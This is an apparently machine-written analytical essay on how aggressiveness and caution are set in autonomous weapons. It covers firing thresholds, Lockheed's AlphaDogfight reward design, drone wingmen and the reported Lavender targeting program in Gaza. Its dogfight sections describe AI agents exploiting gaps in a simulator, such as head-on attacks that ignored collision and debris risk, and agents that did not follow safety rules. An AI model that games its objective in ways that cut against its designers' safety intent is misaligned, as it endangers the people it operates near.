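# The Ethics of Setting Aggressiveness and Caution in Autonomous Military Systems

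## Behavioural dispositions in military machines: what they are

Armed forces now use machines that find and attack targets, fly against other aircraft or advise commanders without a person directing each step. How aggressively or cautiously such a machine behaves depends on how people scored its behaviour in training, what examples they trained it on, how certain a target identification had to be, and what instructions they wrote for it. The ethics of setting aggressiveness and caution deals with those choices, including those people made without noticing.

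Imagine two drones patrolling the same stretch of road. They carry the same camera, recognition software and missile, and both have orders to destroy any rocket launcher on a list of enemy vehicle types. A truck of about the right shape stands half hidden under some trees. The software on both drones puts the chance that it is a launcher at 80 per cent. One drone fires, while the other circles for a better angle and, when it doesn't get one, sends the picture to its operator and waits.

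The two drones differ in disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. They have the same goal, which is to destroy launchers, and the same capability, since both can see the truck equally well and either could hit it. They also have the same permissions. Rules of engagement are the orders in which a military authority sets out when and how its forces may use force. If those rules allow a shot at 80 per cent, the drone that waits is also permitted to fire. Establishing a difference in disposition would take a pattern over hundreds of trucks, in good light and bad, rather than one early shot.

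The cause of the difference is easy to find here, because somebody set the engagement threshold, the level of confidence in a target's identity at which the machine attacks, at 75 per cent on one drone and 95 per cent on the other. The threshold is a setting, meaning any value, weight or instruction through which a person influences a disposition. Other machines act on a policy, a rule learned in training that determines what the machine does in response to what it observes. An inspector may find no single number to look up in such a machine.

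These distinctions are less clear in practice. A drone with a poor camera will often hold fire and look cautious, but if engineers fit a better camera, it will fire far more often even though its threshold for firing hasn't changed. Its apparent caution came from limited capability. Decision theorists might also object that the two drones do have different goals, because one is in effect built to count a mistaken strike as a heavier loss. This objection has some force, since designers often produce caution by deducting points for errors in the reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour during training. But the officer who orders the launchers destroyed gives both drones only that order. Someone else set the penalty for errors earlier, and the officer may not know what it is, which is reason enough to distinguish a drone's goal from its disposition. *Multi-Agent Risks from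 Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists undesirable dispositions, which an AI agent may pick up from competition or human data, separately from undesirable capabilities.

### Four senses of aggressiveness

In general, aggressiveness is readiness to attack, press an advantage or escalate despite risk. Caution is readiness to hold fire, wait, withdraw or ask a human when the facts are uncertain. Both terms are too coarse for an engineering specification, because "risk" can mean at least four different things here, and different people bear each one.

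A military machine may be designed to run a high risk of its own destruction. Losing it costs the owner money and may endanger troops who were relying on it for protection, but there is no crew aboard to be killed. Designers of air combat agents, which are programs that fly fighter aircraft against an opponent, could therefore consider manoeuvres that no instructor would teach a pilot.

A machine may accept a higher chance of hitting the wrong person. Civilians, friendly soldiers, and enemies who have surrendered or been wounded all bear this risk, though none of them had any say in how high it was set. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence to a British parliamentary committee in 2023, the international relations scholar Christian Enemark explains that such mistakes could arise because software can sense an object the size and shape of a rifle without judging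 who is carrying it or why.

Readiness to escalate is a separate disposition. A machine that has it returns fire, or moves to a higher level of force, where a more restrained one would let the incident pass. Its shot may hit the right target and still be a disaster, if the target is a radar station across a border that neither government wanted to cross. The populations of both countries bear this risk, though most of them live far from the border. Enemark sets out an argument that AI could reduce unjust harm in individual incidents and still do more harm than good overall, if attack and defence became too fast for people to follow and conflicts escalated more quickly as a result. Enemark also concedes that such claims about the future are hard to substantiate, whichever side makes them.

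Finally, a machine may take the initiative without asking for approval. The commander then loses the chance to refuse but may still have to answer for what happens. It also endangers the people whom a human check would have saved.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that Enemark discusses, shows that a weapon can be highly aggressive in some of these senses and restrained in others. Once active, it searches a large area for an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. It is destroyed by design, and it needs no link to an operator to choose its target. In those two respects, it is as aggressive as a weapon can be. Yet it attacks only radars, and it cannot exceed a set time limit or fly outside set boundaries. It apparently cannot break off an attack when people unexpectedly come close to the radar, so the narrow target list reduces the danger to bystanders without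 removing it.

Two of the senses can conflict. A drone designed to prioritise its own survival has a reason to shoot early at anything that might be a threat, which endangers people who pose none. If its designers treat it as expendable, it can fly closer and look again. A commander who asks for "a more cautious drone" without specifying what it should be cautious about may therefore get one that protects itself by putting civilians at greater risk.

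### Whether a machine can have a character

People naturally call one drone rash and the other patient. A machine can have a character in the sense of a stable pattern of conduct that lets others predict what it will do, and testers can measure that pattern by flying the drone past a thousand trucks and counting its responses. The case of the two drones falls well short of showing that they have character in a fuller sense that also requires having reasons, feeling fear or pity, and deserving praise or blame.

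Most philosophers who write about these weapons resist the richer sense. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) separate the engineer's notion of autonomy, carrying out a task without direct oversight, from the moral philosopher's notion of a free agent who makes genuine choices. They think it should be settled that machines only execute processes. Enemark reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that moral judgement draws on context and lived experience, while software can only compute and cannot meaningfully be blamed or punished. People in war sometimes spare an enemy whom the rules permit them to kill, and Enemark counts this as a kind of goodness that AI cannot achieve. A drone with a 95 per cent threshold is not showing mercy when it passes up shots that the rules permit.

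The ethical problem of the two drones remains whether or not one accepts any of this, because a drone with a 75 per cent threshold kills the same people with or without an inner life. Talking about a machine's character does harm when it makes the machine sound responsible for the deaths. But insisting that machines merely execute processes is also a problem, because a process can consistently favour shooting without anybody having decided that it should.

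### Autonomous weapons and the degrees of human involvement

People usually define an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The US Department of Defense has a definition of this kind, which Lundgren and Wood quote in full and which expressly includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses a nearly identical definition. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), such a weapon applies force when sensor readings match a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Mines meet that definition, as do some loitering munitions and the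 close-in guns that shoot down missiles. A weapon that only navigates by itself does not, and neither does software that only advises a human. Advisory software can still favour attack, however, so the ethics of dispositions also applies to some systems outside the definition.

Some governments have defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found twelve official definitions. Britain's 2018 definition required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". France described fully autonomous weapons as future systems that did not yet exist. China listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns in ways exceeding human expectations. The campaign group Article 36 objected that Britain's definition was so narrow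 that the government could promise never to build such weapons without giving anything up. Britain has since softened its wording, though Lundgren and Wood still find its definition narrower than the American one.

In September 2026 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on especially harmful arms, reached a common text. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at nearly 130. Lundgren and Wood report that the text covers any weapon that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without further action by its human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that a system's capability determines whether it is covered, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose or primary function. Lundgren and Wood object that this is too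 broad, because even a system built only to shoot down missiles can kill people with falling debris. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the doubt is fair, since Türkiye accepted the wording as merely descriptive and insisted that references to human control set no new legal standard. At the review conference in November, opposition from countries including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it legally binding.

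The agreed text does not distinguish between the two drones over the road. If each can pick out the truck and attack it unaided, both the patient drone and the rash one are autonomous weapons, because the text defines such weapons by capability and leaves out disposition.

How much a disposition matters depends on what people still do after launch. Under what Enemark calls a "green-light" arrangement, a human must approve each attack the machine proposes. Under a "red-light" arrangement, the machine goes ahead within a set time unless a supervisor stops it. In a third arrangement, nobody intervenes after launch, as with a mine or the Harpy. The ICRC reports that people supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can step in, with mines the obvious exception.

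If no human can intervene, the threshold determines whether the machine attacks. If a supervisor can veto attacks, the threshold determines how many the supervisor must catch, and the timer sets how long there is to catch them. Even when a human must approve every strike, a machine with a low threshold will propose more doubtful targets, and Enemark warns that operators who are complacent or overloaded with information come to trust the machine too much. Human approval therefore weakens the effect of an aggressive setting, but how much depends on the human's time and attention.

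### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of war, limit how aggressive any attacker may be. States wrote them into a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. The same treaty prohibits weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit.

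Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. These are unlike things and the law provides no common scale for them, so Enemark asks how anyone is to measure a human life against a military objective.

Precautions in attack require people to do everything feasible beforehand to check that the target is what they think it is, to minimise civilian harm and, where they can, to give warning. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* cites Norway's national manual, under which a planned attack must locate "the right person", and the American one, which requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target. A human who picks the target can finish this work before launch, but when the weapon will find its own target, nobody has yet seen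 the specific target it will attack.

In the ICRC's view, these duties rest on human beings, who cannot transfer them to a machine. Commanders must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. This severe demand makes disposition a legal matter as well as an ethical one, because a commander who doesn't know whether the drone fires at 75 per cent or at 95 cannot make that judgement. Not every state accepts the rules in this form. Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, told the September meeting that it would interpret the agreed text only in line with its own obligations. None of the three rules sets a numerical threshold, and whether firing at 75 or 95 per cent is lawful depends heavily on who might be in the truck, who is standing near it and what would happen if the drone waited.

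The law therefore leaves room for choice, which raises four questions. Did the manufacturer, a ministry or the commander that morning choose 75 for one drone and 95 for the other, or did nobody in particular decide? Can designers set such a trait responsibly, so that a drone that waited on the test range also waits over a crowded town? What would justify one figure over the other, and who oversees the choice and any later change to it? If the truck was carrying farm workers, who is responsible for their deaths? Killings by autonomous drones in Ukraine have already made this last question a practical one.

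## Aggressiveness written into a reward: air combat agents

The two drones over the road differed by a single threshold. When a machine learns from reward instead, its engineers may include a quantity called aggressiveness in the formula that scores its training, but the finished machine contains only the network of learned values. A team at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, wrote and published such a quantity and reported how the resulting agents fought, so outsiders can compare the setting with the agents' behaviour.

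The team used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle in which the agent observes its situation and takes an action, and the simulator returns the new situation and a numerical reward, which may be negative. After many rounds, the agent has a policy that tends to collect a high total reward by the end of the game. Engineers don't have to specify individual turns or dives. They decide what earns points and how many, and the training finds behaviour that scores well, which may not be the behaviour they intended.

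### The aggressiveness factor

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gun fights. An aircraft did damage whenever it held its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, and did more damage at closer range. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet.

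An untrained agent almost never points its nose at a moving fighter, so under those rules it has very little to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore used reward shaping, which means adding points for intermediate behaviour that experts think leads to victory. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) report that an agent lost points for pointing away from its opponent, flying too low or straying into the opponent's sights, and gained points for having the opponent in its own. DeMay and colleagues, who organised the trials, warn that shaping often encourages behaviour nobody intended, and that it limits what an agent can discover because the developer has already specified part of the solution.

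Pope and colleagues trained three policies on different mixtures of these rewards. The "control zone" policy learned to get behind the opponent's tail, where the opponent can do little to shake off a pursuer. The engineers called the other two the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter. For each of them, an "aggressiveness factor" multiplied the reward for having the opponent in its sights. The conservative shooter's factor was a constant 3. The aggressive shooter's factor depended on the distance *d*, in feet:

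2 × ((2,900 − *d*) / 1,900 + 1)

The aggressive policy's factor rose from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet, and was 2 outside that range. At 1,950 feet it was 3, the same as the conservative shooter's. Within the range, the aggressive policy therefore earned less than the conservative one for shots from farther than 1,950 feet and more for closer shots.

A second factor adjusted the penalty for being in the opponent's sights in the same way. The conservative shooter's penalty was −3 at any distance. The aggressive shooter's penalty ranged from −2 at 4,100 feet to −4 at 400 feet, and matched the conservative shooter's at 2,250 feet.

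To get the reward, the formula also multiplies each factor by a range term, which for the agent's own shots fades out near 1,000 and 2,900 feet. This gives the following rewards for a well-aimed shot, shown next to the damage the game awarded for the same shot.

| Distance (feet) | Aggressive shooter's factor | Aggressive shooter's reward | Conservative shooter's reward | Damage per second in the game |
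|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| 1,950 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| 1,200 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| 800 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

The aggressive shooter's factor peaks at 1,000 feet, but its reward peaks at about 1,200 feet. At 800 feet, both shooters received almost no reward for a shot that did nearly the maximum damage the game allowed.

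### A conservative policy that evades aggressively

The names fit the policies' behaviour fairly well in attack, but they are reversed in defence. In attack, the aggressive shooter went for the most damaging shots even where they left it open to a counter-move, while the conservative shooter tried to stay in a scoring position, even if it earned few points there. In defence, the conservative policy was penalised as much for a distant threat as for a close one, so it dodged both equally hard, and Pope and colleagues describe it as the more aggressive evader. The aggressive policy did less to avoid a distant opponent. The name "conservative" could therefore have misled a buyer who wanted a steadier aircraft.

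Pope and colleagues also report each shooter's results against the team's more complete agents, over 100 games per opponent. The conservative shooter won an average of 28 games against the most aggressive opponents and 22 against the most defensive. The aggressive shooter, despite its name, did slightly worse against the aggressive opponents, winning an average of 19 games compared with 22 against the defensive ones. This evidence is thin, because the aggressive group had only two members and the defensive group three, and a gap of three games in a hundred could easily be chance.

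Agent 9b was among both the agents that won most often by gunfire and those that lost least often. Readiness to attack and success at avoiding fire are evidently not opposite ends of a single scale, so one number labelled "aggressiveness" cannot describe both.

The factor also does not explain the most noticeable difference in behaviour. The control zone policy had the same factors as the conservative shooter, 3 and −3, yet it manoeuvred behind the opponent, while both shooters attacked from any side, including head on. Pope and colleagues attribute this to a different part of the formula. For the shooters, they had replaced a term that rewarded being behind the opponent with one that depended only on where the agent's nose was pointing.

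Aggressiveness here means only the willingness to risk the agent's own aircraft, and the aircraft's owner bears that risk. The only other aircraft in the simulator was always an enemy, and the formula did not address mistaken identity or whether to fire on a correctly identified target.

### Switching between dispositions

In the agent that Lockheed entered, a network called the policy selector assessed the fight ten times a second and chose which of the three policies flew the aircraft. The engineers trained the selector on a separate reward, with factors of 5 and −5. Its choices varied with the position of the two aircraft and with the opponent. It divided the time among the policies quite differently against an opponent that moved at random than against a copy of itself. Against every opponent, the combination did at least as well as the best single policy.

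The engineers wrote the menu of dispositions and decided how to score the selector's choices, but nobody decided whether the aircraft should be bold or careful at any given moment. The agent's aggressiveness could be described only for a particular opponent and starting position.

The team judged the character of the separate policies partly by having two experts, a former pilot and an Air Force officer, watch a few playbacks. The engineers revised the rewards until they were satisfied. A few playbacks may be enough to catch a plainly wrong policy, but they are unlikely to show behavior that occurs once in a thousand fights.

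The team chose the final agent by score. Each version played 100 games against each of three opponents, and the team entered 9b because it had the widest margin, with 134 more wins than losses. Version 9a, which differed only in having one day less of training, had a margin of 116. Like most selection by competition, this method favours whatever disposition happens to win.

The agent's behaviour also depended on the hardware it ran on, which no one could have predicted from the reward formula. When the engineers ran the same network on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about a millionth. Because the agent acted fifty times per simulated second, these differences accumulated, and it lost some fights it would otherwise have won. The team cut off the extra decimal places and retrained all the policies.

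### Head-on attacks and the rules they broke

Lockheed's agent came second, losing the final by sixteen kills to four to an agent from Heron Systems, a small company. Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent and fired head on. Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes it veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Against other agents it recorded 213 kills and 16 deaths. It then won 5–0 against an Air Force weapons instructor, call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. Lockheed's agent also beat him 5–0. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) called Heron's agent "extremely aggressive".

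In the final, Lockheed's agent scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's, but its shots did less damage because they came from farther away. Inside 800 feet, Lockheed's agent tended to break off and look for a better position, while Heron's pressed on. Pope and colleagues suspect a training decision caused this. Practice fights that began within gun range had ended too quickly for the agent to learn much, so the engineers gave both aircraft ten times their normal health. They also gave the agent no information about its opponent's health. They concluded that they had "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories".

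That suspicion has not been tested, and the formula suggests another possible cause. A shot from 800 feet earned almost nothing in training, so the agent had little reason to stay for one. Either the extra health or the range term may have changed the agent's aggressiveness more than the factor named "aggressiveness" did. Such a factor affects behavior only through training, together with the rest of the training setup. Its value alone does not tell designers what effect it will have, so those who want to know have to train the agent and measure what it does against many opponents and from many positions.

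Fighter pilots don't practise Heron's tactic. A US Navy squadron commander explained in TWZ's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that training rules prohibit gun shots from the front because aircraft pointing at each other may collide. Most aviators therefore never acquire the habit. The commander estimated that a human would have about three seconds to aim and fire while avoiding the other aircraft, and noted that the agent gave no attention to its own survival. The agent made 15 valid gun attacks against Banger, who made none.

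Pilots in training normally stay at least 500 feet apart. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the limit also makes sense in real combat, since a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. In the simulator, the fight ended as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero, so debris could not harm the winner. Heron's tactic worked well in the game partly because the game left out this risk, which the pilots' rules take into account. The simulator also gave every agent perfect information about its opponent's position, which DeMay and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

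### Safety norms on a real aircraft

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put learned agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries two pilots. The programme's agents had also won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots. But they had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, combat training rules or weapons engagement zones, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* adds that the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft until it broke. Engineers added one before the live dogfights.

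Those dogfights took place in September 2023 against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A flew defensively at first and only gradually went on the offensive. DARPA reported no violations of the training rules, which codify airmen's safety and ethical norms, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, says they never had to during the dogfights. The Air Force has kept the results classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the more restrained agents also won less often.

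These norms protect the aircraft, the people in it and the pilot of the other jet. Rules for mock combat between friendly aircraft do not determine whom a machine may attack in a war or how much certainty an attack requires.

Designers can also enforce a norm outside the learned policy. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of software that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within set limits. The software passed all 14 test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so the tests don't establish how well the software would restrain a learned agent. Still, this approach has an advantage over a penalty in the reward, because an agent may learn to accept a penalty when the gain is large enough. But the software wouldn't make an aggressive agent any less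 aggressive within the limits.

Designers can also restrain an agent to suit its job. EpiSci, another company from the AlphaDogfight Trials, had its agent fly a simulated Chinese fighter against a human pilot in a real aircraft, and limited it to behaviour useful for training beginners. "It wasn't kill-at-any-cost," the company's Chris Gentile told The Batch, an AI newsletter. The agent could still react to its opponent's tactics and mistakes.

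Engineers could make such changes quickly on the X-62A. In Defense News' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall recalls a flight in an AI-modified F-16 after which the testers ran a million simulations and adjusted the software overnight, so that it could fly again the next day. The agent's behaviour could be adjusted through its software but not from the cockpit, and each adjustment could make earlier test results a poorer guide to what the agent would do.

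### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force wants about a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) reports that the service chose two for production in June 2026, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. The U.S. Air Force briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* lists "risk-tolerant platforms" among the programme's attributes. Risking an aircraft with nobody aboard is easy to defend, but that doesn't justify accepting more risk to other people.

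Each drone carries two kinds of software. The flight software handles basic operations and keeps the aircraft safe. The mission software determines how to carry out a human pilot's basic directions, and an Air Force officer described it as "essentially the pilot in the seat". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that in February 2026 a prototype of the FQ-44 switched in flight from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's own, and flew the same test points with both.

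The Air Force separates the two kinds of software so that it can update the mission software often without endangering the aircraft. The separation does not provide similar assurance about how aggressive the software will be. Two programs that complete the same test points may still differ in how readily they would press an attack, as the two drones over the road did. Testers would find the difference only if they designed the test points to expose it.

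The Air Force can therefore change how a drone behaves by changing its software. A pilot can also direct a drone during a flight. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that an F-22 pilot gave an FQ-44 "high-level directives" in the air in October 2026. The pilot uses such directives to determine what the drone should do, but it is less clear whether the pilot can also set how much risk it should take. According to SpaceWar, Collins Aerospace, which supplies mission software for the FQ-42, describes its product as adapting to the pilot's working style. If it does, a drone may behave differently with different pilots even though none of them chose the difference.

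The drones are also taking on more combat tasks. By July 2026, an FQ-44 prototype had fired an inert air-to-air missile. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Shield AI's software had flown several drones in formation, using tactics for combat beyond visual range. The Air Force still expects a person to make the lethal decisions, but that person may be short of attention. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey's warning in December that the mental load is already "literally overwhelming" operators. When a pilot has less attention to spare for a drone, its conduct depends more on the disposition it acquired in training.

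## Firing thresholds and attitudes to risk

The aggressiveness factor in Lockheed's reward formula was a poor predictor of how the finished agent would fight. An engagement threshold is easier to interpret, and a short calculation shows what choosing 75 or 95 per cent commits a person to.

### The exchange rate inside a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the truck under the trees is a rocket launcher. Destroying a launcher is worth *B*. Destroying anything else, along with whoever is inside it, costs *L*. If holding fire counts as zero, the expected value of an attack is

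*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the drone should attack only when the probability that the strike would be correct is above 0.9. If the two weigh the same, the threshold is 0.5. Conversely, a threshold of *t* implies that the harm of a wrongful strike, *L*, is *t* / (1 − *t*) times the benefit of a correct one, *B*.

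| Threshold | Correct strikes needed to outweigh one wrongful strike |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Whoever sets the threshold therefore also sets an exchange rate between destroyed launchers and dead farm workers, whether or not they realize it. Near the top of the scale, the rate changes much faster than the threshold does. An engineer who lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 because the drone keeps missing launchers more than halves the weight given to a wrongful strike, though the engineer may think of the adjustment as small. The arithmetic doesn't determine which values of *B* and *L* are defensible.

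Counting inaction as zero is appropriate when a drone has one chance to fire and loses nothing by passing it up. If the launcher is about to hit a town, holding fire allows harm, which in effect adds to *B* and lowers the threshold. The threshold rises if the drone can circle for a better angle. Suppose a second look would settle what the truck is, and the truck has a probability *q* of still being there. The expected value of waiting is then *pqB*, and firing at once is better only when *p* exceeds *L* / (*L* + (1 − *q*)*B*). With *L* at three times *B*, a drone that cannot look again should fire above 0.75. If it can look again and the truck is 90 per cent likely to stay put, it should wait unless it is already about 97 per cent sure. The right threshold therefore depends on the situation, even when the value placed on a life stays the same.

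### Why a threshold does not fix the error rate

At a firing threshold of 0.9, the share of strikes that are correct depends on the people or vehicles the machine is observing, so it may be lower than the nine in ten that the threshold seems to guarantee.

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, examines 50 fighters and 950 civilians. It flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. That is 45 fighters and about 48 civilians, so just over half the people it flags are civilians. Its maker could still truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate, because it sorted about 95 per cent of the 1,000 people correctly.

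The cause is the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. If 300 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same program would flag 270 fighters and 35 civilians, so 89 per cent of the people on its list would be fighters.

This matters for the threshold because the derivation requires *p* to be a real probability. Of all the targets that a machine scores at 0.9, nine in ten must be lawful. Engineers call such scores calibrated. Suppose they calibrate the program on the population with 300 fighters, so that everyone it flags gets a score of 0.89. If the army then uses it where only 50 in 1,000 people are fighters, it will still score each flagged person at 0.89, although fewer than half of them are fighters. A commander who had set the threshold at 0.85, to count a wrongful strike nearly six times as heavily as a correct one, would be approving strikes at roughly even odds, and nothing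 on the screen would show that the odds had changed.

Scores can also be overconfident because they are based on limited data. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose that regulators weigh the likelihood and severity of harm together with "background knowledge", meaning the soundness of the information behind a probability. A threshold on the score alone leaves this out, so a drone set to fire at 0.9 will fire whether it reached that score after an hour of clear video or after one blurred frame of a kind that was rare in its training data.

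Even if a system is perfectly calibrated, its firing threshold limits only the proportion of wrongful strikes, not their number. An army that carries out 10,000 strikes at a threshold of 0.95 may hit up to about 500 wrong targets without any fault in the software.

### Values, beliefs and attitudes to risk

Two commanders could agree on *B*, *L* and *p* and still disagree about whether to fire. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this kind of disagreement with two people choosing a restaurant. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable place more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. They agree that they have a 50 per cent chance of a table at the first and are certain of one at the second. Nate takes the chance and Kate doesn't, because they differ in their risk attitude, meaning how much weight they give to bad or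 uncertain outcomes beyond their average value.

Expected value can't represent this difference because it depends only on the average. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility to represent it. The method ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and starts with the value of the worst, since the agent is sure of getting at least that. It then adds each increase in value from one outcome to the next, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least the better outcome. The result equals expected value if *r* leaves probabilities unchanged, while an *r* that shrinks them represents aversion to risk.

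If a strike has a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth +10 and a 0.1 chance of one worth −50, its expected value is 9 − 5 = +4, so a risk-neutral agent attacks. An agent that squares the probability of the better outcome weights the 60-point difference between the outcomes by 0.81 instead of 0.9. It values the strike at −50 + (0.81 × 60) = −1.4, so it holds fire.

Squaring the probabilities raises the threshold from *L* / (*L* + *B*) to the square root of that fraction. With these values, a risk-neutral agent fires above 0.83 and the risk-averse one above 0.91. An agent that took square roots of probabilities, which gives extra weight to the better outcome, would fire above 0.69. The three agents could therefore make different decisions about the same truck, even though they put the same values on correct and wrongful strikes.

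An inspector who finds a threshold of 0.95 therefore cannot tell why the designer chose it. The designer may have been risk-neutral and counted a wrongful strike as 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, or may have counted it as about nine times as bad and squared the probabilities. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a third diner, Tate, who avoids the fashionable restaurant because he dislikes its food, not because he dislikes risk. Many decision theorists would treat Kate's caution as part of her values too. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this may not fit how people actually choose and that it hides what Nate and Kate have in common. The distinction matters for weapons because a ministry that finds its drones too cautious should know whether it is changing the value assigned to a civilian life or the willingness to risk one. It would also have to decide whose risk attitude the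 drones should have.

Defenders of expected value argue that people who follow it do better in the long run. A package of 100 of these strikes has an expected value of +400. If the errors are independent, squaring the probabilities lowers the risk-averse agent's valuation only to about +300, so the agent would refuse each strike on its own but approve all 100 together. This result depends heavily on independence. If a flaw in the training data makes the strikes all right or all wrong together, the package is one gamble a hundred times the size, and the agent values it at −140. Even when the errors are independent, averaging protects only the attacker. About ten of the hundred strikes hit the wrong target, and the people killed in those ten don't benefit from the success of the other ninety.

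### Lavender, a reported case

Reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza describe settings of this kind, though the Israeli military denies much of their content. +972 Magazine's "Lavender" (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender had no weapon attached, so it falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. It produced names, and officers authorised the strikes, often on family homes at night.

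According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name, just enough to confirm that the target was a man. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If the 90 per cent figure held for all of these, about 3,700 were marked in error.

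The staff avoided the base-rate mistake because they looked for errors among the people flagged. But their result applied only to the threshold in use when they drew the sample, and the officers said the threshold changed. One said that on days when they ran short of people with high enough ratings, "we attacked at a lower threshold". People added at a lower threshold have lower ratings, so they probably include a larger share of errors than the sample did. What counted as a correct identification also changed. The same officer said that at times the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender then flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

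Accepting more doubtful targets can be justified when few targets are available. When aircraft are scarce, striking a doubtful target means forgoing a better one, but when aircraft are idle it doesn't. This would justify lowering the threshold to *L* / (*L* + *B*) but no further, because a shortage of targets changes neither the benefit of a correct strike (*B*) nor the harm of a wrongful one (*L*). The officer described superiors shouting for more targets but mentioned no such limit.

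It is also doubtful that the ratings were probabilities. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), relying partly on press investigations, describes the technique as positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program is trained on a small number of confirmed militants and rates everyone else by their likeness to them. A rating of 90 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of being a militant. To convert ratings into probabilities, engineers would need to know how many of the unlabelled people were militants, and the army had built the tool because it had not kept track of junior militants.

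A separate setting limited how many civilians a strike could be expected to kill. Two of the officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, when it had previously allowed none. One recalled that the limit fell to five, which made it difficult to strike family homes, and then rose again. The army on several occasions accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander.

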